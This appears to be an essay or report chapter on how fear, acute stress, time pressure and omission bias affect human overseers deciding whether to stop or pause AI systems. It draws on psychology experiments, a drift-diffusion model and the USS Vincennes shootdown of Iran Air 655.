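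In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) proposed that feelings can also affect people's behaviour without changing their estimate of the risk. People judge a risk by its probability and severity, but their fear also depends on how vividly they can picture the outcome, how soon it might happen and what they have lived through. When their fear conflicts with their judgement, they often act on the fear, as people with phobias do even though they typically know that they have little to be afraid of. Slovic's theory allows for such conflicts, but it mostly treats feelings as information that people use to reach a judgement.

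The theory predicts that fear will respond weakly to probability, because people picture a disaster in much the same way whether its probability is 1% or 10%. Loewenstein and colleagues cite experiments in which people waited through a countdown to a possible electric shock while researchers recorded their heart rate and skin conductance. Stronger shocks caused more arousal, but the probability of the shock made no difference unless it was zero.

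The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the narrower claim that people under strong emotion tend to disregard how unlikely a feared event is (*Probability Neglect*, Sunstein, 2002). He used it to explain public reactions to anthrax, abandoned waste dumps and the pesticide Alar, and argued for institutions that restrain policies based on unfounded fears. He later extended the argument to terrorism (*Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, Sunstein, 2003).

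The affect heuristic predicts that a frightened overseer, if asked just before a shutdown, would overestimate the probability of harm. Under the risk-as-feelings hypothesis, the overseer's estimate may be sound, but the overseer acts against it. If Sunstein is right, the overseer may not have thought about the probability at all. Better information about the odds would help an overseer who overestimates them, but it might do nothing for one who already knows the odds and is too afraid to act on them.

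### The price of avoiding a shock

The best-known evidence comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people for the most they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or receiving a brief but painful electric shock, and varied the probability of the bad outcome. Loewenstein and colleagues report these figures:

| Outcome to avoid | Price at a 1% chance | Price at a 99% chance | Increase |
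|---|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 | 18 times |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 1.4 times |

People offered $10 to avoid a near-certain shock and $7 to avoid a 1% chance of one, seventy times the roughly 10 cents that the lower probability would justify. They also offered too much to avoid a small chance of losing cash, but only by a factor of about five.

When the chance was 1%, people offered seven times as much to avoid the shock as to avoid the cash loss, but at 99% they offered less to avoid the shock than the cash loss. Insensitivity to probability may therefore lead people to do too little about a likely danger as well as too much about an unlikely one.

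Rottenstreich and Hsee found a similar reversal with something pleasant. They asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss, but when the chance of getting it was 1%, 70% did.

### Later tests

The kiss result did not replicate. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated the study with 7,218 participants. Of those offered a 1% chance of the kiss, 47% chose it, compared with 51% of those offered it for certain. The difference was tiny and in the opposite direction to the original. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists this as the only attempt to repeat any of the work in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). The failure weakens the general theory but is only weak evidence about the shock prices, because a pleasant daydream about a film star may not affect choices the way dread does.

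*A shocking experiment* (2007) is a closer test, although not a direct replication. Its participants chose between lotteries with real electric shocks as the bad outcomes. They distorted probabilities about as much as people in earlier studies did when the outcome was losing money. If dread had a special effect, the distortion should have been greater for shocks.

Other experiments do find a difference. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, asked 40 students how much they would pay to avoid each of twelve side effects of a drug, such as fever or memory loss. The students then chose between pairs of drugs, each with some probability of causing a side effect. They also chose between pairs of lotteries with the same probabilities of losing the sums they had named.

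Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid a fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. One drug has a 15% chance of causing fever and the other a 10% chance of causing insomnia. Multiplying price by probability gives an expected loss of 3 francs for the fever drug and 2.50 for the insomnia drug, so the student should choose the insomnia drug. Someone who ignores the probabilities would choose the fever drug, because fever is the milder side effect.

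When the choices involved money, the multiplying strategy best fitted 60% of the students, and a strategy that ignores probability best fitted 5%. When the choices involved side effects, the figures were 30% and 45%. On average, students reversed their preference between the money and side-effect versions of a problem 46% of the time.

But participants may not have neglected probability as completely as those figures suggest. In another of the paper's studies, 96 students had to click on boxes to see the outcomes and probabilities. For each pair of drugs, they looked at the probabilities 4.0 times on average and at the side effects 4.5 times. When the outcomes were amounts of money, they looked at the probabilities and the amounts about 5.5 times each. So they paid less attention to probabilities when choosing between drugs, but didn't ignore them. A statistical model in which people distort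 probabilities also explained the drug choices about as well as one in which people ignore them.

People may be insensitive to probability for a reason other than dread. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, argue that people handle probabilities better with money because a sum of money, unlike insomnia, is already a number that they can easily combine with a probability. On this view, an overseer might ignore the odds of a privacy breach because nobody has put a number on how bad it would be.

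A later preprint, *Beyond Lotteries*, helps separate the two explanations because all the outcomes it compares are non-monetary. In its eye-tracking study, 68 people paid less attention to probabilities and were more cautious when the worst possible outcome was more upsetting. McGraw and colleagues' explanation does not predict that pattern by itself, so emotion probably plays some part.

Together, these studies support the claim that people give less weight to probability when an outcome is upsetting and hard to put a number on. In the shock experiment, people's responses barely changed with probability, but that may be an extreme case.

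It is also unclear how well any of this applies to overseers, who usually decide on behalf of others. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study by Eisenberg, Baron and Seligman in which anxious people made more cautious choices than less anxious people when deciding for themselves, but not when deciding for someone else. An overseer may therefore feel less dread about harm to strangers than a patient feels about a side effect. But an overseer who could lose their job over the decision also has something personal to dread.

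### Two alerts

Suppose AI agents write software updates for a company that makes medical devices, and an overseer can stop them. One alert suggests a 0.1% chance of serious harm, and another a 10% chance. As before, the harm would be 49 times as bad as a needless stop, so the threshold for stopping the agents is 2%. An overseer who follows it lets them run after the first alert and stops them after the second.

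A second overseer's response depends on how easy the harm is to picture and hardly varies with its probability. If a faulty update might make pacemakers fail, the overseer imagines patients collapsing in the street and stops the agents after either alert. If the update might make a scanner miss slightly more tumours, causing the same number of deaths over several years, no image comes to mind and the overseer lets the agents keep running after either alert.

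The table shows the expected costs for 1,000 alerts of each kind, counting a needless stop as 1.

| Overseer | 1,000 alerts at 0.1% | 1,000 alerts at 10% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the threshold | 49 (lets run) | 900 (stops) | 949 |
| Insensitive, vivid harm | 999 (stops) | 900 (stops) | 1,899 |
| Insensitive, abstract harm | 49 (lets run) | 4,900 (lets run) | 4,949 |

The insensitive overseer makes 999 needless stops after weak pacemaker alerts to prevent one harmful update. With scanners, the same overseer lets through 100 harmful updates even though the strong alerts justified stopping them. The second error is worse here, but only because weak and strong alerts are equally common. If weak alerts were ten times as common, the total loss would be 10,890 for pacemakers, where the harm is vivid, and 5,390 for scanners, where it is abstract.

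Real people are seldom this rigid, but insurance buyers make both kinds of error. In one study that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people would pay more for flight insurance that covered death from terrorism than for insurance that covered death from any cause, including terrorism. Yet flood insurance is hard to sell even with heavy subsidies, although people who have been through a flood, or know someone who has, are much more likely to buy it. Vividness can therefore correct neglect as well as cause overreaction, as Sunstein argues in *Worst-Case Scenarios*. Reminding the overseer of a real case in which a scanner missed tumours might keep them from failing to stop a system when they should.

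Dread may also make an overseer prefer shutdown to containment. If fear depends mainly on whether harm is possible, eliminating a risk will feel far better than nearly eliminating it. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* argues that people give up too much to eliminate a risk of one in a thousand. Suppose the agents have a 1% chance of doing harm, and cutting them off from the company's servers would lower it to 0.1% at a fifth of the cost of a shutdown. The expected cost is about 0.25 for containment, 0.99 for a shutdown and 0.49 for doing nothing. An overseer who can't bear the remaining 0.1% risk would choose a shutdown, despite its higher expected cost.

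Very strong fear can also make people avoid information. Researchers showed films about smoking and lung cancer to visitors at a state fair. Those who saw the most frightening film cut down on smoking more than the others but were less willing to have a chest X-ray. A frightened overseer might similarly shut a system down and then put off reading the logs that would show whether the shutdown was necessary.

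### When dread is a good reason to stop

A response that hardly varies with the stated probability can be reasonable if the overseer has grounds to distrust the number. Suppose a monitoring tool puts the chance of harm at 0.1%, but the overseer thinks there is a 5% chance that the tool has failed, in which case the real chance of harm would be 40%. The overall probability is then

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 40% ≈ 2.1%,

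which is just above the threshold. The same doubt raises a stated 10% to about 11.5%. The two alerts, which appeared to differ by a factor of a hundred, really differ by a factor of about five and a half. The overseer may not be able to explain any of this and may only feel that a reading of 0.1% is no comfort.

Dread may also reflect harm missing from the figures. If whoever set H counted the deaths but not the collapse of public trust in pacemakers, the overseer's alarm may be closer to the truth than the formula. But the missing harm would have to be large, because stopping at a probability of 0.1% is justified only if the total harm is about 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, or roughly twenty times the figure in the example.

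Irreversible harm may be a reason to pause the system while someone investigates. A one-hour pause might cause only a twentieth of the losses of a full stop, which would lower the threshold to about 0.1%. The weak alert would then roughly justify a pause, but not a shutdown. The argument is weaker where even a short interruption could do permanent damage, as on the intensive care ward.

These defences hold only if the dread responds to what the numbers leave out. The overseer's dread was probably a response to real uncertainty if it fades once an independent team has checked the monitoring tool, but it was a response to the description if it fades when a colleague describes the same deaths in duller language. Hidden severity also cannot explain the flight insurance result, because the policy that people valued less covered everything the other one did.

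Loewenstein and colleagues point out that the patients in the brain-injury studies lost money because of how the experimenters had designed the game, so the studies don't prove that people need fear to choose well, as is sometimes claimed. Had the frightening decks of cards paid better on average, the patients would have won more than healthy players, whose fear would have kept them away from the best option. An overseer's dread can be just as harmful if the frightening AI system is also the one that medical patients most need.

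People also pay for peace of mind. When warranty buyers explained their choices, they talked about sleeping well at night and thought about the odds of a breakdown only if someone supplied them. Peace of mind may also account for part of the $7 that people offered to avoid a 1% chance of a shock. It is a good reason to spend one's own money, but a much weaker reason for an overseer to switch off a system that other people depend on.

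## Acute stress and time pressure

Overseers may have to decide under acute stress, time pressure, or both. Acute stress is the body and mind's short-lived response to a threat or demand. Time pressure means having less time than one needs to decide. An overseer may be stressed because senior managers are watching, even with all afternoon to decide. Another who has handled the same alert many times may stay calm with only two minutes.

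Acute stress may harm a decision by making it harder to keep track of the evidence, while a deadline can harm it by limiting how much evidence a person can gather. Pausing an AI system gives its overseer more time but may not calm them down.

### How the body responds, and when

The body responds to a stressor in two waves. Within seconds, nerves and the adrenal glands release catecholamines, such as adrenaline and noradrenaline, which raise heart rate and blood pressure. In the second wave, a chain of signals from the brain causes the adrenal glands to release cortisol, a hormone that makes stored energy available. Cortisol usually peaks roughly 20 to 40 minutes after the stressor begins.

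Both systems described in *Acute Stress Impacts Executive‐Social Function* also act on the brain. According to *Hydrocortisone decreases metacognitive efficiency independent of perceived stress*, they weaken control by the prefrontal cortex, which people use to plan and restrain themselves. They also strengthen the amygdala, which responds to threats.

An overseer who acts within five minutes of an alarm acts before cortisol has peaked. Cortisol may be near its peak half an hour later, when the alarm is over and the overseer has to decide whether to reconnect the system. Many laboratory experiments resemble the later decision more than the first. Researchers stress participants by having them give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of stern judges, or hold a hand in ice water, and then often wait 15 or 20 minutes for cortisol to rise before testing them.

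### Working memory, inhibition and flexibility

Executive functions are the abilities that let people plan and pursue a goal. They include working memory, inhibition and flexibility. Working memory keeps information in mind and updates it. Inhibition holds back an action (response inhibition) or shuts out distracting information (cognitive inhibition). Flexibility lets people switch to a new rule or way of thinking.

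*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) combined 51 studies with 2,486 participants. It reports the effect of stress as g, the average difference between stressed and unstressed groups in standard deviations. The last column below compares a random stressed person with a random unstressed one, so 50% would mean no effect.

| Function | An overseer uses it to | Effect of stress (g) | Chance that the stressed person does worse |
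|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory, all tasks | Remember which tools an agent can reach | −0.20 | 56% |
| Working memory, heavy load | Keep track of several agents and alerts | −0.30 | 58% |
| Flexibility | Drop a first theory of what went wrong | −0.30 | 58% |
| Cognitive inhibition | Ignore irrelevant alerts | −0.21 | 56% |
| Response inhibition | Resist pressing stop by reflex | +0.30 | 42% |

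The effect on working memory came almost entirely from demanding tasks. With a lighter load it was −0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Stress might therefore make an overseer lose track when comparing the logs of six agents, but not when watching one chatbot. Harsher stressors also impaired working memory more, by about 0.13 for each step on a five-step scale that ran from stressful videos to mock captivity.

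The improvement in response inhibition suggests that stress doesn't necessarily make people impulsive. Shields and colleagues describe a state in which people react more to whatever stands out but have more control over their actions. A stressed overseer might focus on the most alarming line of a log without impulsively shutting the system down.

The results for inhibition are less secure than those for working memory. Dang (2017) argued that the meta-analysis had put several tasks in the wrong category, including repeating a list in order, which Dang thought tested working memory. Shields (2017) replied that the categories were based on earlier research. The estimate for flexibility comes from only six studies with 280 participants.

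Cortisol seems to explain little of these effects. Stressors that raised cortisol more did not impair working memory or inhibition more. Shields and colleagues also compared their results with studies in which people took cortisol as a drug. The drug impaired working memory in the first hour but improved it later. It improved inhibition at first and impaired it after about three hours, and it had no detectable effect on cognitive flexibility.

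Under real stress, by contrast, working memory got worse over time, but the trend was no longer clear once the researchers adjusted for how carefully each study had excluded other influences. Even a small dose of the drug raises cortisol four or five times as much as stress does, so higher cortisol under stress cannot explain the difference. Adrenaline, inflammation and worry may each contribute, but the meta-analysis could not separate their effects.

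Cortisol may still affect how well people can judge whether they are right. In the hydrocortisone study, people who took the hormone had lower metacognitive efficiency, meaning their confidence was a poorer guide to their accuracy. If the same happens to an overseer who puts the probability of harm at 3%, colleagues would learn less than usual from hearing that the overseer is sure of that estimate.

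### Does stress make people take risks?

*Decision-making under stress* (Starcke and Brand, 2012) reviewed experiments published since 1985 and concluded that whether stress helps or harms decisions depends on the task. In the pair's 2016 meta-analysis of 32 datasets from 1,829 participants, stressed people made slightly riskier, more reward-seeking and less advantageous choices, with an average effect of 0.17 standard deviations.

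The effect came from tasks in which taking more risk was a mistake, such as card games where the decks with the biggest prizes lose money in the long run. The effect was 0.26 in those tasks and 0.01 in others. Stressors that people had to interpret, such as a speech before judges, had an effect of 0.19. Purely physical stressors, such as ice water, had an effect of 0.09, which was not statistically significant. The size of the hormonal response, the delay between the stressor and the decision, age and gender made no significant difference.

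*Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* summarises the two mechanisms Starcke and Brand proposed for how stress affects decisions. Stress may change the release of dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal reward, so that people are more attracted to large, immediate gains and give less weight to possible losses. Stress may also weaken the prefrontal cortex, so that people choose unsystematically and without considering every option.

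The first mechanism could matter when a company decides whether to release a model, because the launch brings an immediate reward and any harm comes later. If half of calm overseers would mistakenly approve a release, an effect of 0.26 would raise that share to about 60% among stressed overseers. But nobody has tested this with AI releases, and several later findings fit the theory poorly.

*No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* combined 11 studies of choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. Stress had no consistent effect, although people should have chosen the smaller sum more often if stress made immediate rewards more attractive. In *Making decisions immediately post-stress*, participants could take a certain win or gamble on a 10%, 25% or 50% chance of winning. They gambled less just after stress, the opposite of what Starcke and Brand found. Testing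 people this soon after stress may reflect the overseer's first five minutes better than experiments that wait for cortisol to rise.

Stress may also change how people respond to some kinds of uncertainty but not others. In *Acute stress affects risk taking but not ambiguity aversion*, Buckert, Schwieren and colleagues (2014) tested 75 people on lotteries with stated or unknown odds. Stress changed their choices only when they knew the odds, which overseers rarely do. In *The Effects of Social Context and Acute Stress on Decision Making*, stressed people tolerated more uncertainty about a gamble but less about other people, betting more money than unstressed participants did and entrusting less to a partner. An overseer who relies on a developer's assurances faces both kinds of uncertainty.

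Researchers also disagree about whether stress affects men's and women's risk-taking differently. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* lists studies in which stress made men take more risks and women fewer, others in which it made men more cautious, and others in which it affected both sexes alike or had no effect. This evidence gives organisations no good reason to choose overseers by sex.

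Some experiments even found that stress improved decisions. In *Exposure to acute stress enhances decision-making competence*, Shields, Lam and colleagues (2016) gave 61 students a stressful speech and arithmetic task and 58 others an easy version. All of them then answered questions that test, for example, whether a person makes the same choice when a description emphasizes the benefits as when it emphasizes the drawbacks. The stressed students scored higher. Unlike most gambling tasks, these questions have right answers, and people who score well on them have fewer bad outcomes, such as spending a night in jail. But the students answered in a quiet cubicle about 15 minutes after the stressor had ended, with nothing at stake. Their situation was more like that of an overseer writing up an incident afterwards than that of one responding as it happens.

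In *Can certain types of decision making be enhanced by stress?*, the psychologist Modupe Akinola studied decisions closer to an emergency. Police officers completed a stressful task and then decided, in a computer simulation, whether to shoot armed and unarmed men. Officers whose cortisol rose more made fewer errors. This does not show that cortisol improved their aim or judgement, because the officers whose cortisol rose most may have differed in other ways, such as how seriously they took the task.

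Some of the disagreement may come from treating all stress as the same. *Decisions Under Distress* distinguishes a challenge state, in which people find a situation demanding but think they can cope, from a threat state, in which the demands seem to exceed their resources. An overseer who has a working stop button and knows how to use it may be in a challenge state, while one who lacks both the button and the knowledge may be in a threat state.

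### Habits and premature choices

According to a well-known theory, stress makes people act out of habit. In 2009 and 2010 the psychologists Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf reported experiments in which participants learned to choose symbols on a screen to get chocolate milk or orange juice. The participants then ate chocolate pudding or oranges until they were full. Someone acting on a goal should stop choosing the symbol for the flavour they no longer want. Unstressed participants stopped, but stressed participants kept choosing it, whether the stress came before or after the learning.

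Suppose an overseer has dismissed the same alert two hundred times because it was always false. An update then makes the alert reliable, and the overseer knows this. If stress favours habit, they might still dismiss the alert without reading it during an emergency.

Smeets, Ashton and colleagues (2023), in *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?*, repeated both experiments as exactly as they could and analysed data from 80 and 95 people. Stressed and unstressed participants behaved alike, but both groups kept choosing the unwanted flavour, possibly because eating one food until full had made the other less appealing too. The unstressed group therefore showed no goal-directed behaviour for stress to disrupt, so the replications did not confirm the theory but did not properly test it either.

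Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, trained 129 people over hundreds of trials to press a particular key for each picture, then gave them a task that sometimes required the other key. The old habit slowed people down or caused errors to the same extent in the stressed and unstressed groups. Other studies, including *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning* (Meier, Staresina and colleagues, 2022), support the theory that stress shifts people from goal-directed action towards habit. Several studies found this shift only in some people, such as those with poor working memory or a strong cortisol response. The evidence is too mixed to predict that a typical overseer will fall back on habit under stress.

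Stress may also make people choose before looking at all the options. In a 1987 experiment by the psychologist Giora Keinan, 101 students solved decision problems on a computer under controllable stress, uncontrollable stress or no stress. Both stressed groups answered before seeing every alternative more often than the unstressed group did, and they jumped between alternatives in a less orderly way. Whether they could control the stress made no difference. The students had no time limit, so a deadline cannot explain the result.

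An overseer under stress may overlook containment. In the earlier example of a system with a 1% chance of doing harm, containment was the right choice because it prevented the same harm as a shutdown at a fifth of the cost. An overseer who considered only shutting that system down or letting it run would let it run, at more than twice the expected cost of containment.

### The drift-diffusion model of time pressure

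Time pressure can cause errors even in a calm person. Psychologists often explain this with the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of evidence. For example, an overseer might read a log to decide whether an AI agent is dangerous. The total starts at zero, rises with each suspicious entry and falls with each reassuring one. The overseer stops the agent if the total reaches an upper limit, a, and leaves it running if the total reaches the lower limit, −a.

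Suppose the agent really is dangerous. The total then tends to rise at an average rate v, the drift, but individual entries can mislead, and s measures how much they make the total fluctuate. If the total happens to reach −a first, the result is a missed stop. The probability of such an error is

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2av/s²)).

The mean decision time follows from the error rate. If e is the error rate, the total ends at a in a share 1 − e of cases and at −a in a share e, so on average it ends at a(1 − 2e). Because it gets there at an average speed of v, the mean time is a(1 − 2e)/v, which works out as

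mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av/s²).

Here the standard function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the evidence gets clearer or the limits move apart. For a harmless agent, the total tends to fall instead, and the same formulas give the rate of needless stops.

An overseer who is short of time can decide sooner by settling for less evidence, which means lowering the evidence threshold a. With drift rate v = 0.5 and noise s = 1, lowering a from 2 to 1 cuts the mean decision time from 3.05 units to 0.92 but raises the error rate from 12% to 27%.

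Stress could also produce the same error rate by lowering v. A stressed overseer who keeps losing their place in the log may extract less from each entry. Fear could also make the overseer suspicious from the start, so that the total begins closer to the limit for stopping. The table shows the effect each change would have on its own.

| Overseer | Mean decision time | Missed stops | Needless stops |
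|---|---|---|---|
| Calm and unhurried (a = 2, v = 0.5) | 3.05 | 12% | 12% |
| Hurried (a = 1) | 0.92 | 27% | 27% |
| Extracts half as much from the evidence (v = 0.25) | 3.70 | 27% | 27% |
| Suspicious (starts halfway to stopping) | 1.74 if the agent is dangerous, 3.15 if not | 3% | 36% |

The hurried overseer makes as many mistakes as the one who has trouble with the evidence, but takes a quarter of the time. More time would help the hurried overseer. The one who has trouble with the evidence is already slow, and might do better with a clearer log or a colleague to read it with them. The suspicious overseer misses fewer necessary stops but makes more needless ones. If a missed stop is 49 times as bad as a needless one, this is better when the agent is as likely to be dangerous as not, but worse when only one agent in a hundred is dangerous.

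Researchers developed the model mainly for choices that take a second or two, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving. Decisions about AI systems can take minutes or hours and involve phone calls, so the numbers here are only illustrative. The claims that stress lowers v and that fear moves the starting point are also assumptions. The experiments on working memory make the first plausible but do not establish it.

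### When the faster decision is worth its errors

More errors can be a price worth paying if harm grows while the overseer deliberates. Let L be the loss from a wrong decision and c the loss from each unit of delay. The expected cost of a decision is then the error rate times L, plus the mean time times c. For the slower overseer in the example this is 0.12L + 3.05c, and for the faster one 0.27L + 0.92c. The faster decision is cheaper when

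c > 0.07L,

or when each unit of delay costs more than about 7% of what a mistake would cost. With L = 100, the totals are as follows.

| Cost of each unit of delay (c) | Slower decision (a = 2) | Faster decision (a = 1) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 29 | Slower |
| 7 | 33 | 33 | About equal |
| 15 | 58 | 41 | Faster |

If an agent is sorting invoices into the wrong folders, ten more minutes make little difference, and the overseer should keep reading. If the agent is copying patient records to an unknown server, every minute may expose more patients, so the overseer should probably act on weaker evidence.

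This calculation treats both kinds of error as equally bad and counts delay as harmful even when the agent is harmless. If delay is harmful only when the agent is dangerous, and half the agents that trigger alerts are dangerous, c would have to be twice as high to justify the faster decision.

Pausing the agent reduces c, because the overseer can read the log while nothing more leaves the server.

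### The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Department of Defense's inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes, so the case offers a rare record of both what people under stress believed and what their instruments showed.

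The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship was making sharp turns at 30 knots to aim the other. About seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the order to fire. Fogarty calculated that the captain, Will Rogers, had known of a possible air threat for three minutes and 40 seconds. General George Crist, who reviewed Fogarty's report, thought Rogers had less than a minute to decide.

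The first error came early, when an operator picked up an identification signal that American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14 fighters and announced an F-14. The airliner was not sending that signal. The operator's equipment may still have been set to the range of the airfield and picked up the signal of a military aircraft on the ground. Most of the team adopted the label. One officer jumped up and said that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

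The second error is harder to explain. The airliner climbed throughout, but in the last minute a petty officer whose job was to pass on tactical information reported that it was descending towards the ship. He repeated this whenever the line was free and, by one account, ended up yelling. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats could have seen the correct altitude on the console in front of him, but he passed on the report without checking. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. Rogers gave the order to fire about 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

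| | Crew's report after the shooting | Ship's data tapes |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | Linked to F-14s | Consistent with an airliner |
| Altitude | 7,800 feet and descending | About 12,900 feet and climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | About 385 knots |

Because the testimony conflicted so badly with the tapes, Fogarty sent for a psychiatrist and a physiologist. They attributed the petty officer's false reports to fatigue, combat, stress and tension. They also suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening rejects information that does not fit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, Fogarty concluded that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role.

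This explanation fits the laboratory finding that stress reduces flexibility, since the crew held on to their first theory. But the laboratory effect is modest, and no calm crew was in the same position. The closest comparison is the USS Sides, another American warship nearby, whose captain judged the aircraft to be no threat. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a flight carrying pilgrims. But the airliner was not heading for the Sides, so its captain had another reason to be less worried.

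The officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the misreading mattered. Crist thought the report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. He argued in his endorsement of the report that Rogers would have had to treat any unidentified aircraft as hostile if it was approaching his ship and ignoring warnings. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from the ship's computers.

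Critics questioned the finding that nobody on the ship was to blame. An editorial in the Los Angeles Times, *Tragedy Without Blame*, called it reasonable to raise combat stress but reported that others doubted whether every decision that day was prudent. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee planned his own investigation. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* listed false statements Crowe made soon after the shooting, including that the airliner was diving and had left its normal air corridor.

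ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) places the Vincennes in Iranian territorial waters, where it was chasing the gunboats, although the crew's radio warnings to the airliner had described the ship as operating in international waters. If ADST is right, some of the stress and time pressure resulted from an earlier decision to pursue the gunboats.

An explanation based on stress also omits how the Navy and the captain had organised the work, which would have been the same for a calm crew. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to a different post, and Crist thought the replacement's inexperience had removed a check on the reports. The large screens Rogers was watching did not show altitude.

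More time would not necessarily have saved the airliner. In the drift-diffusion model, waiting helps because the evidence tends to point towards the truth, but the reports reaching Rogers on the Vincennes pointed away from it. If the drift rate v is −0.5 instead of 0.5, raising the threshold a from 1 to 2 increases errors from 73% to 88%, because the longer a person listens to misleading reports, the surer they become of the wrong answer. A glance at the console could have helped, and would have taken seconds.

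An AI overseer could face the same problem if a colleague misreads a log and keeps announcing that an agent has escaped its test environment. But most overseers would not be in physical danger. Many could also pause the agent while someone else checked the log, an option Rogers did not have with an aircraft closing on his ship at more than six miles a minute.

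## Why people delay or fail to stop

Overseers can keep waiting when the evidence already justifies stopping an AI system. One possible cause is anticipated regret, the regret a person expects to feel if a choice turns out badly. An overseer might delay shutting down a hospital's AI system to avoid the regret of learning afterward that it had been working properly.

An overseer can imagine regretting a shutdown, but can also imagine leaving the system on and learning the next day that it had injured someone. Anticipated regret favours waiting only if the shutdown feels worse to imagine, and it often does. In 1982 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two investors who would each have been $1,200 richer had they chosen differently. One had switched shares, and the other had considered switching but kept what he had. A large majority of people thought the one who switched would feel more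 regret. Omission bias is a related tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting.

### Reluctance to vaccinate

The best-known experiments on omission bias in decisions used imaginary vaccines. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, told 53 undergraduates about a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent every case, but its side effects would kill some children, not necessarily the ones the disease would have killed. The students stated the highest death rate from side effects at which they thought a government should still require the vaccine.

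If only the number of deaths matters, the answer is 9 in 10,000. Only 9% of the students answered 9 or more, 57% answered between 1 and 8, and 23% would accept no deaths from the vaccine. Making the vaccine five times as expensive hardly changed the answers. But when the researchers specified that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway, 47% accepted the maximum.

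Some of those students objected to compulsion, which is separate from omission bias, so a second experiment also asked 28 students whether they would vaccinate their own child. On average, they would accept a vaccine that killed up to about 5.5 in 10,000 children, and their answers about a compulsory law were similar. They accepted 7.1 deaths per 10,000 if the children died because the vaccine had failed to protect them rather than from its side effects.

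When students explained their reluctance, many wrote that a death from the vaccine would be their fault in a way that a death from flu would not.

Participants also became more reluctant to vaccinate when they learned that all the vaccine deaths would occur in a small group of susceptible children whom no available test could identify. This didn't change the overall death rate, but the rate they would accept from the vaccine fell from about 5.5 to 4.4. Learning of a similar group for the flu had no clear effect. An overseer who knows that a shutdown will hurt some of a system's users, but can't find out which, may hesitate for the same reason. They may be less troubled by not knowing whom the system will hurt if it stays on.

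The students' average answer implies that they counted one death from the vaccine as about 1.8 deaths from the disease. If an overseer weighted the loss from a needless stop the same way, S would feel like 1.8 instead of 1. With H at 49, the decision threshold would rise from 2% to about 3.6%. This is a rough guide at best, because a needless stop usually wastes time and money, and people may feel less responsible for those losses than for a child's death.

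Ritov and Baron wrote that most participants in their studies showed no bias, which is hard to reconcile with their first experiment, where four in five students set a limit below 9. In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb argued that this whole line of research had not convincingly shown a general reluctance to vaccinate.

Evidence from real vaccination decisions can also be read in more than one way. For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues sent a survey to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Those who did not vaccinate were more likely to show omission bias, but they were also more likely to believe that vaccinating was more dangerous than not vaccinating, which would be a reason to refuse the vaccine even without the bias.

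Later research supports omission bias more strongly in moral judgement than in choice. In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated a 1991 experiment. The 313 people in the repeat also judged harm through action as more immoral than harm through inaction. The meta-analysis *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021) combined 21 samples and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide margin of error (0.14 to 0.77) and some signs of publication bias. The effect was larger for morality and blame than for decisions. An overseer may therefore be right to expect harsher criticism for a harmful shutdown than for a harmful delay, even if they do not consider the shutdown worse.

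### When people regret inaction more

Under some conditions people regret inaction more than action. In *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002) asked Dutch students which of two football coaches would feel more regret after losing 3–0. One coach had fielded three new players and the other had left his team unchanged. The students' answers depended on how the previous match had gone. The figures below combine three experiments.

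| Previous match | More regret for the coach who changed the team | More regret for the coach who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Won 4–0 | 91% | 9% |
| Not mentioned | 78% | 22% |
| Lost 4–0 | 31% | 69% |

People expect a coach to do something after a defeat, so they held the passive coach more responsible for the next defeat. These responsibility ratings statistically accounted for the difference in regret.

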